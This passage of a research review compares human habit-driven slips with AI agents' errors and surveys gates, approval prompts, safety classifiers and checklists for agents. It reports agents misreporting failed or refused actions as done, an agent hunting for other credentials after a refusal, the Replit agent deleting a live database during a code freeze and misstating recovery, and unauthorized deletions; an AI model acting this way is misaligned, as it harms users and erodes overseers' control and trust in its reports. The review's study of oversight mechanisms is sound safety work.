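About nine out of ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles involved an unnecessary trick. Memorization seems to have contributed. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). A strong routine competing with a weaker one would produce this pattern.

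The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorized solution to overcome. Their results show that the altered riddles are easy, but not that people resist a familiar answer better than models do.

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, so the effect has not disappeared, though it has shrunk in at least one family of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest. But Claude Opus 4.6, also a 2026 model, had one of the largest drops. Many of the models can do extended reasoning before answering, which might have helped, but the researchers ran them all without it.

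Other altered problems give similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 variations of 25 classic logic puzzles. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse than people on the variations. *MedEinst* (2026) used medical cases with subtle evidence against the obvious diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than weaker models on ordinary cases but was misled more often by the altered ones, with a "bias trap rate" of 60.9 per cent.

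### Pictures of familiar things

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models that take both pictures and text, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They altered pictures of well-known things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a dog, and asked the models to count the stripes or legs. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of their answers would have been right for the unaltered versions.

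Removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy to 38 per cent. In Norman and Shallice's terms, a background that matches the usual scene may help trigger the usual answer. Telling the models to double-check made little difference.

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, each pair made up of a normal and an altered version. Average accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but fell to 47.5 per cent on altered ones. People got 97.5 per cent of the altered pictures right, but this figure uses the majority answer of 25 people per picture, so one person would probably do somewhat worse.

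The rise from 17 to 49.5 per cent between 2025 and 2026 can't be read as progress because the two sets of pictures differ too much. Vo and colleagues included optical illusions and game boards with an extra row, which are hard to judge for other reasons. Some of the changes in the newer set are very obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads. The models still have a strong tendency to give the familiar count, which made up 77 per cent of their errors on the altered pictures.

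The models gave the familiar count 64 to 67 per cent of the time when a part had been removed, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, but only 22 to 36 per cent of the time when a part had been added. If the same holds in other tasks, a model asked to inspect an agent's work may be worse at noticing a skipped step than an extra one.

### Reasoning back to the familiar problem

Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that this often made capture-like errors worse, although it should help, since people need deliberate control to overcome a habit. One of their puzzles resembles Fibonacci's problem about how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, but states that the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. One reasoning model reinterpreted the infertility as temporary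 and worked out the usual sequence.

Jang and colleagues wanted to exclude runs in which a model had simply missed the altered condition. They used another AI model to judge whether the early reasoning reflected the condition, and then calculated

score = (runs that registered the condition and gave the right answer) / (runs that registered the condition)

The table gives results for three models on 80 altered puzzles, with extended reasoning switched off and on.

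| Model | Registered the condition, off and on | Score, off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% and 96.3% | 74.3% and 38.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% and 79.7% | 80.0% and 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% and 94.1% | 70.1% and 69.4% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B noted the condition in about 96 of every 100 runs and still gave a wrong answer in 59 of them. This nearly meets the test for a capture-like error, but a model can mention a condition without being able to use it, and some wrong answers may have been unrelated to the familiar puzzle.

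These are all 2025 models, and there is little more recent evidence on reasoning. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned on reasoning in four models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, so reasoning does not always strengthen the familiar answer. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the altered puzzles with current reasoning models, so it is unclear whether the effect has shrunk.

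The rabbit example also shows why "capture-like" is the better term. The model changed the condition and then solved the wrong problem correctly, rather than forgetting the condition while it worked. In a person, that would be a mistake, not a slip.

### Agents that copy an earlier call

AI agents act through tool calls, which are requests for a program to do something, such as create a calendar entry. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a tool changes after an agent has learned to use it. In one example, an agent books a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". With the next request, the agent receives a tool description showing the new name, but it writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the call and ignores the unknown field, so the meeting has no participants, but the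 agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

Xu and colleagues ran more than 12,000 such episodes with six models from 2026. They compared agents that had just done a similar task on the current version of the tool, agents that had just done one on another version, and agents with no earlier task.

| Documentation of the tool | No earlier task | Earlier task on the current version | Earlier task on another version |
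|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% successful | 100% | 26–49% |
| Leaves out what a number means | 63% | 100% | 23% |

This study fits the behavioral test best of all. The agents had the right information, and in the renamed-field case it was in the description they had just received. The same models nearly always used that information correctly when they had no earlier call to copy. Agents with experience rarely checked, like the pilot who answers "set" from memory. At most 6 per cent searched the documentation before acting. One wrote that it could search again but already knew the format from its previous search.

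The experiment probably overstates how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues deliberately changed the tool and built services that gave no error message. Several of the six models are also small, fast versions, and stronger ones might do better. But the lack of error messages is realistic. The researchers cite a test in which four of five commercial services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error.

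A failure message does not always break the routine either. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the card-sorting test that patients with frontal lobe damage find difficult. Agents had several interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked reliably, and the reliable group changed without warning. After a switch to a group that had never been reliable before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39 per cent of its turns and GPT-5.5 completed 87 per cent. GPT-5.5 did well largely because it kept calling other groups alongside the reliable one, whereas the other three models tested were much more likely to settle into a fixed routine.

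Newer versions of a model do not necessarily adapt faster. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts how often agents use a command after a rule change has made it invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.38 such calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33, and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93. Some of these calls may be reasonable, since an agent may need one failure to discover the change.

### Following written procedures

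Many organizations want agents to follow the kind of written procedure that airlines give to pilots. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, now called SOPBench, with 663 tasks in banking, healthcare, a library, an online market and a motor vehicle department. Before it books a driving test, for instance, the agent must verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. A program checks the final result and whether the agent carried out each verification, so an agent that guesses correctly without verifying still fails.

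GPT-4o passed 69 per cent of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49 per cent. On the healthcare tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 91.5 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers tested o1 only on healthcare because of its cost. All three models are now old.

Results for later models come from other benchmarks. *One Step at a Time* (2026) cites scores on SOP-Bench, a separate set of more than 2,000 tasks despite the similar name. Claude 4 Opus succeeded on 72.4 per cent of them and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63.3 per cent. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents keep to conditions they have observed during a task.

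| Model | Success on ContractBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% |

Agents have clearly become better at this since GPT-4o, but a new version can be worse than the one it replaces. An organization that has tested its procedures with one model can't assume the results hold for the next.

Few of these failures may be capture-like. An agent may instead misunderstand a rule, lose track of a long procedure or give in to a customer who asks for an exception. Li and colleagues found that such requests lowered scores further. The published scores do not separate these causes, so they set only an upper limit on how often agents followed a familiar routine instead of the written one.

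### Other explanations

Lack of ability explains some of the errors but not most. The wrong answers cluster on the familiar number of legs, whereas they would spread over many numbers if the models could not count. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's image-processing part, and it identified the number of legs with 95 per cent accuracy, so the information was available inside the system even though the answer did not reflect it.

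Misreading is harder to rule out, because an agent can read something without using it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that agents regularly found planted solutions but did not act on them.

In a long task, an agent may also lose track of an early instruction after thousands of later lines. This could explain some failures on the procedure benchmarks. It can't explain errors on a two-sentence riddle, and it is unlikely to explain why agents ignored a tool description they had just received.

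Models sometimes take the altered detail for a typing error, but this seems to be a minor cause of their wrong answers. Someone who writes "permanently infertile" in a rabbit puzzle may well have miscopied it, and a helpful assistant might say so and answer the usual question. Jang and colleagues found models reasoning this way, and then added hints to altered mathematics problems, including a statement that the problem contained no typing errors. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 33 per cent to between 38 and 45 per cent, depending on the hint, still well below its 75 per cent on the original problems. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures had been altered, accuracy rose by only about four points.

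Copying a call that worked a minute ago is also a sensible guess, since most tools do not change between two requests. The driver's right turn is sensible too, because it is correct five days a week. The error is relying on the guess when information that contradicts it is available.

Even when a model has clearly given a familiar response instead of the correct one, the source of that response may be uncertain. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested models on altered puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Some answers contradicted the altered text, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had memorized the published solution or were following patterns from more common languages.

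### Where the comparison with people breaks down

To prevent capture errors in people, supervisors can look for tiredness, hurry and interruptions. But a model can make a capture-like error at any hour, even on the only question it has been asked. For models, the better warning signs are that a task closely resembles a common one or that something has recently changed.

An agent's routine can also form much faster than a person's. The Saturday driver has made hundreds of weekday trips, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment one earlier task was enough, and more tasks made the problem worse. Training can have a similar effect. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) swapped an agent's task for one that required a different action. The longer the agent had been trained on examples, the more likely it was to stick to the old action.

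But some of these routines, unlike a driver's memory of last week's trips, are in text that software can edit. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call just after it has failed. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, but replacing the failed call in the agent's record with a description of what had gone wrong eliminated exact repeats in every model.

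Copies of a model are likely to share their errors. Drivers with the same habit will slip at different times, but when a service renames a field, every agent with an outdated record may fail on the same day. Different models may also share errors. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four models puzzles with several correct solutions and found that each model kept returning to one solution, often the same one as other models. This evidence is indirect because any of the solutions was acceptable, but a shared preference could also lead two models to the same wrong answer.

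That matters when one model checks another. Suppose a second copy of the model would miss 20 per cent of errors on its own. At the nuclear handbook's "high" level of dependence (*a* = 1/2), it would miss 60 per cent of the errors that got past the first copy. Nobody appears to have measured *a* for AI agents that check each other's tool calls.

People also tend to discover a capture error when they arrive at the wrong place, but the agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment usually did not notice their errors. With complete documentation, they reported the task as done in 347 of the 348 runs that failed after a change, so a user who relied on the agent's report would have caught almost none of these errors.

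Having a person watch every step is not a practical substitute. If an agent makes a tool call every five seconds and a reviewer spends 4.2 seconds on each, as clinicians did on the confirmation window in New York, the reviewer will be busy for 50 minutes of every hour. One reviewer could not keep up with two such agents, and would probably stop reading the calls long before the end of the first hour.

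## Gates and human approval for AI agents' actions

A gate is a program that runs between an agent's AI model and its tools, so no tool call takes effect until the gate allows it. It can check calls much faster than a person can, and it checks the thousandth call as thoroughly as the first. Some decisions still need a person because they depend on what the user wants, which a program cannot look up.

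### How a gate decides

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a booking. A gate would handle the agent's call in five steps.

1. The agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool. Nothing has happened to the booking yet.
2. The gate looks up the booking in the airline's database.
3. It tests the airline's rule, which depends on the fare, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip.
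4. It allows the call, refuses it with a reason, or refers it to a person.
5. It records the call and the decision.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on a simulated airline service desk. In one task, the customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The gate looked up the booking because the customer's or the agent's account of it might be wrong. Agents handled the request correctly in all 16 runs with the gate and in at most one of 16 without it.

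A gate's record matters when a later decision depends on an earlier one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that writes to its record just before the tool runs. If a payment tool then fails to reply, the record shows that the first payment may have gone through, so the agent cannot simply pay again.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a gate breaks down. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the call through, so that a programming error does not block legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues' gate refuses any call if it cannot get the facts it needs. The take-off warning at Detroit was of the first type, since the crew could still take off when the warning lost power. For a call that could destroy data, refusal is usually safer.

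### Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts for agents

One of Reddy and colleagues' gates is an interlock that blocks any change to a record the agent has not read during the current session. But an agent could satisfy the interlock by opening the record and still make its usual call, like the agents that ignored the renamed calendar field.

A lock-in can keep an agent from ending a task too early. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules, some of which can apply when an agent tries to finish. A developer could use such a rule to keep a programming task open until the software passes its tests. The agent must not be able to edit those tests, or it could pass by weakening them. The task also needs another way to end in case a test is wrong, just as the hospital block on warfarin needed more room for exceptions.

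A lockout can work by withholding credentials, the passwords and keys a program needs to log in to another system. An agent without the password for a live database cannot change it with any command, including commands that nobody thought to forbid. This works only if the agent cannot find another password. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent that was refused tried other credentials it had found, though the gate refused those too. A barrier that prevents slips may not stop an agent that looks for a way around it.

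### A trial run on the live database

Suppose a company wants to add a column to its customer table. An agent has made this change 20 times on a test copy of the database, correcting faults as it went. The user now asks for a trial run on the live database, in which the software reports what the change would do but alters nothing. Unlike the previous 20 calls, the new one must target the live database and specify a trial run, and the agent could slip on either.

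| | On the test copy | On the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | The familiar call | Alters customers' data without permission |
| Trial run | Harmless, but tests the wrong database | What the user asked for |

The dangerous slip is switching to the live database but leaving out the trial setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempts to change a live database's structure among its own agents' past errors. Anthropic attributes these errors to agents taking more initiative than the user wanted, so they may not have been slips.

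A simple gate could use this rule:

```
when the agent asks to run a database change:
    target = ask the server which database this connection reaches
    if target is unknown:             decision = refuse
    else if target is a test copy:    decision = allow
    else if the call is a trial run:  decision = allow
    else:                             decision = refer to a person
    record the call, the target and the decision
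    carry out the decision
```

This rule catches the dangerous slip because the gate refers a call to a person when the server identifies the database as live and the call has no trial setting. The gate uses the server's identification rather than the connection's label because a connection named "test" may lead to live data.

But the rule misses the other slip, in which the agent adds the trial setting but keeps the old connection. The gate allows the call because it cannot harm the live database. The agent then reports that the trial went well, and the user may schedule the real change because of a trial that never touched the live database. A rule that allowed only a trial run on the live database would catch both slips, but someone would have to write it for this one task. It would also stop the agent from going back to the test copy to fix a fault that the trial revealed.

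The gate can also miss a database change. If the agent puts the change inside a script, the gate may receive only a request to run the script. Sankar and colleagues' gate blocks general shell commands (text commands to the computer) because it cannot determine their effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command first in an isolated copy of the system and judging what it did. This would expose the hidden change, but it takes longer than reading the command.

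A correct check can go out of date if the system changes before the agent acts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines this problem. In the example, a colleague could redirect the connection to the live database just after the gate identified it as a test copy. Sankar and colleagues reduce this risk by tying a user's confirmation to one exact call and one version of the data, so the agent cannot reuse the confirmation for something else.

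### What tests of gates have found

Each of Wang and colleagues' rules has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule might check before each bank transfer whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The response can also be to stop the task, take a different action or have the model reconsider.

In tests, an agent that controls a robot arm carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as property damage, without the rules and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the rules took one to three milliseconds, while a task took 10 to 25 seconds on average. These times exclude any wait for a person's approval, which could easily take longer than the task itself.

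In another test, Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky requests, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

We can learn little about slips from these tests, because the agents were following harmful instructions rather than departing from good ones. Wang and colleagues also wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so the results show that rules can stop known dangers, but not that anyone would have thought of the right rule before an accident. Rules written by an AI model also had problems. One meant to prevent liquid damage banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant.

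Reddy and colleagues' airline test is closer to ordinary errors. The agents had the airline's policy in writing, but the booking tools would carry out a forbidden change without an error message. With four gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and the gain was nearly the same in a larger repeat of the experiment. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Both models are now old. The researchers also wrote the gates for the policy they tested and did not check whether a stronger reminder in the instructions would have worked as well.

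They audited each gate by comparing the calls it blocked with a correct solution to the task.

| What the gate was meant to block | Calls blocked | Blocked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that the policy protects | 161 | 0 |
| Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 20 |
| Changing baggage against the policy | 42 | 40 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

Overall, about one in five blocks (60 of 302) were wrong. The cancellation gate produced nearly all the benefit, and success rose slightly when the researchers removed any of the others. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. The baggage gate, for example, would keep making the same error until someone corrected its rule.

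An agent may still fail to finish its task after a correct block. In one of the airline tasks, the agent was repeatedly refused and never found a permitted solution. Norman's advice to put a cue beside a block seems to apply here. When Sankar and colleagues tested five small models, task success was 72.7 per cent without their gate and 68.9 per cent with it. It was 70.9 per cent when each refusal included the broken rule and a hint about what to do next.

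Without the gate, those models made at least 33 calls that broke the gate's rules and changed data, and with it they made none, as expected, because the same rules define both the violation and the block. An AI judge that compared the agents' actions with the full written policy still found violations in 5.6 per cent of runs with the gate, down from 9.7 per cent without it. The judge makes errors, but some of the remaining violations probably involved parts of the policy that the gate's rules did not cover.

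The number of blocks is a poor measure of the harm a gate prevents. Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped 1,702 calls in two rounds of testing, while one round without it had only about 33 known forbidden changes. Many of the blocked calls were probably repeats or calls the tools would have rejected anyway. *POLAR* (2026) recorded 1,745 blocks by another gate and likewise concludes that such a log cannot show how much harm the gate prevented or how often it was wrong.

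Lockouts can interfere most with ordinary work. In a separate set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Many of those tasks were impossible without changing data. Tailoring permissions to each task is less restrictive, but it can still block necessary actions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two AI models that chose permissions automatically. One withheld a necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks and the other in 11 per cent. Users who face that many false refusals have the same reason to switch off the gate that drivers had to disconnect the seat-belt interlock.

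### The Replit database deletion

The best-known deletion of live data by an AI agent happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. SaaStr, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's company, published a first-hand account. After nine days of work on an app, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and had repeated the instruction in capital letters eleven times.

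The warnings were only text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system could enforce them. The agent also had direct access to the live data because the app used one database for both development and real customers. SaaStr says this had never occurred to the team.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He believed it at first, but in a post on 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the restore function had worked. The Stack criticized him for accepting the agent's word. His experience is still a good reason to keep a recovery procedure that does not depend on the agent's description of it.

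SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. That doesn't show whether the deletion resembled a capture error. The agent may have repeated a routine for resetting test data, misjudged what the empty results meant or lost track of the freeze. A lockout would have prevented the deletion in any of these cases.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion of a live database was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and that the company had begun separating development databases from live ones. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, this separation then became standard for new apps. Replit also added a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze.

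Replit now describes three layers of protection. The agent connects to the development database and cannot modify the live one. To look at live data, it uses a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version of an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one only after the user approves them.

That last step can still cause data loss indirectly. If the agent deletes a table from the development database by mistake, publishing the app could delete the same table from the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test them on a copy first, but the final protection is a person who reads the warning before approving the change.

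### What approval rates can and cannot show

Many coding agents also ask for approval before they run a command. Anthropic reported that users of its agent Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent. It reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

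A high approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped paying attention. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 per cent, while one who approves everything without reading will approve 100 per cent. A rate of 97 per cent would be lower than either. To judge users' attention, we would need to know how many of the commands they should have refused.

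Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of individual commands. This shows that users don't accept everything automatically. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, and they may reject one just to ask for changes.

Planting a dangerous command is a better test of human approval. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research company, to work on programming tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. A classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block each command, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

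This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing the danger, though the rate may differ in real work. The testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were in a study. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and nobody appears to have repeated the study independently.

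The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the decline, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the later figure may partly reflect their haste. Even the early rate is low, which suggests that showing fewer prompts would not be enough to make people read them.

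The results also allow an estimate of the dependence between the two checks. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands (11.0 per cent) and 110 of the 910 that testers had approved (12.1 per cent). The equation used for nuclear plants gives an *a* of (0.121 − 0.110)/(1 − 0.110), or about 0.01, so the two checks failed almost independently. Yet using both would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110, because the testers missed 86 per cent of the 1,053.

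### Helping people make the right decision

Some prompts do not give even an attentive user enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. For instance, a request to run the script "setup.py" looks routine but does not show what is in the script. Prompts should therefore show both the text of a command and its effect, such as how many customer records it would delete.

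Users who turn off the prompts may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is gradually drifting from its task, but is much less useful against a single wrong command, which may do its damage before anyone reads it.

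Anthropic has since given most of this work to the classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this "auto mode" is now the usual starting mode on every plan. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands over to the user.

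In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

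Such a classifier could catch the dangerous slip in the database example by comparing the agent's call with the user's request for a trial run. It would be less likely to catch the trial run on the wrong database, because that call is harmless and the classifier screens for harm. It also does not receive tool output, which may be needed to tell which database the connection reaches.

Agents can also reduce the number of prompts by asking the user to approve a plan once instead of each command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several systems that do this. Plan approval should help with mistakes, since the user can reject a bad plan before the agent starts. But it does little against slips. The user in the database example would rightly approve "trial run on the live database", and the agent could still leave out the trial setting when it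 made the call.

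## Checklists and read-back checks for AI agents

A gate that screens only for harm will allow a trial run on the wrong database. A checklist could cover this case with an item such as "Which database does this connection reach?" This helps only if the item comes up before the call and the answer is true. Developers can arrange this in three ways.

| Design | What raises the item | What decides that it is done | How it breaks |
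|---|---|---|---|
| List in the agent's instructions | The agent | The agent | The agent stops following the list, or other software deletes it |
| List presented by a separate program | The program, at a transition point | The agent | The agent reads the item and acts against it |
| List with verified items | The program | A program or another model | The verifier has wrong facts or shares the agent's errors |

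### A list in the instructions

A checklist is easy to add to an agent's instructions, but like Northwest's taxi checklist, it has no trigger of its own, so the agent has to recognize when each item applies.

An agent can also lose its checklist during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so many agents replace the early part of the session with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the user restated that instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13.

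In a larger test with many kinds of instructions, summaries kept only 17 per cent of the instructions on average. A component that stored the instructions separately and attached them to each summary kept more than 90 per cent.

An instruction can lose its effect even when it remains in the agent's context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that are told at the start to run tests after every edit and later stop doing so. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models were much worse at acting on a standing instruction at the right moment than at recalling a stated fact, and did worse as the text grew longer. Sato's train drivers had a similar problem with temporary speed limits, although the cause in a model may be quite different.

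### A list that a program presents

A separate program can supply the missing trigger. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* receives a short reminder just before a decision that often goes wrong, so the reminder is the most recent text in the model's context. *OPRD* (2026) uses similar reminders, each with a trigger that a program can detect without knowing the right answer. Each reminder applies only to the agent's next decision, and the program sends nothing if no reminder fits.

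*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared ways of presenting a list to an agent. The agent ran a simulated purchasing project over 44 turns, while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again. In one condition the agent had only the conversation. In another it also saw an accurate checklist at every turn. In a third, a program told it how to handle the step the user had just mentioned, for example by noting that the step was already done. In the fourth, the program also blocked actions that broke the project's rules. An episode counted as a success only if the agent made no errors.

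| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction about the current step | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction, and refusal of wrong actions | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Showing the agent an accurate checklist often didn't prevent the error. In one episode the agent wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and repeated it. An instruction about the current step helped much more, just as a passenger saying "straight on here" would help the Saturday driver more than a list of errands on the dashboard.

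Stronger models may need less help. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, working from the conversation alone, succeeded in all 32 episodes when its instructions said that each step should happen only once. Without that sentence, it succeeded in 16. But 32 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent.

### Items that something else verifies

The refusals in the last row of the table are a simple form of verification. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies this to written policies, blocking any tool that changes data until tool results confirm each prerequisite. *Think Before You Act* (2026) splits the checklist between programs, which check facts such as the status of a booking, and a separate model, which answers fixed questions about the conversation. The system also checks whether an agent is trying to finish too early. In tests with eleven agents, it consistently improved results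 on simulated telecom support and a benchmark of tool calls, but results on an airline service desk were mixed.

A verifier can also make things worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model matched each request to a step. When another model reworded the requests, matching accuracy fell from 100 to about 97.7 per cent, or roughly one error per 44-turn episode. These errors cut success from 100 to 78 per cent with refusals and from 92 to 58 per cent with instructions alone. The plain checklist, which did not depend on this matching, stayed at about 61 per cent.

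On another benchmark, the agent had to judge from free text whether it was time to act. The smaller model scored 55 per cent when a program enforced that judgment and 63 per cent with no help. The program rejected about 22 of the agent's choices per run, 17 of which were correct. Verification therefore suits items with a factual answer, such as whether a payment has cleared. For judgment calls, it may be better to show the agent the record and let it decide.

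The agent also needs to be told immediately when an action is refused. When Zhang and colleagues' program reported refusals only on the next turn, the agent's replies presented 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. When the program reported them in the same turn, the replies presented none of 89 that way.

### Training on checklists

Developers can also use checklists to train a model, rather than giving it one to use while it works. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) had a large model write a list of yes-or-no requirements for each of 130,000 user requests. It wrote the requirements by examining answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. A judge model then scored pairs of answers on every item, and short programs helped score items that code can test exactly, such as whether a word appears.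 The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

The trained model met 84.1 per cent of the requirements on one instruction-following benchmark, up from 78.1 per cent. It improved on all five benchmarks, whereas every other training signal the researchers tried lowered at least one score. However, a model trained on one of the other signals reached 83.5 per cent on the first benchmark, and a model trained on another did much better on a test of general conversation.

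In early runs, models sometimes satisfied the list by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer, much as Ontario's staff could complete a form without holding the conversation. Viswanathan and colleagues added to every list an item requiring a direct response to the request.

The trained model is not given a checklist when it answers, so this is evidence that checklists make a good training signal. It does not show that an agent with a checklist makes fewer slips. The training requests also came from conversations of at most two turns, which gives a model little chance to lose track of an earlier instruction.

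### Agents that check their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents' own checks on command-line tasks with the benchmark's official test. The researchers replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution and ran the official test on that solution.

| Measure | Average of ten agents |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
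| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Solutions that were right when the check found no error | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

Unlike the crew at Detroit, who never started their checklist, these agents almost always checked their work. Their checks missed nearly two in five wrong solutions, and solutions that passed had only about an even chance of being right. That chance would be higher on easier tasks, since the averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right here.

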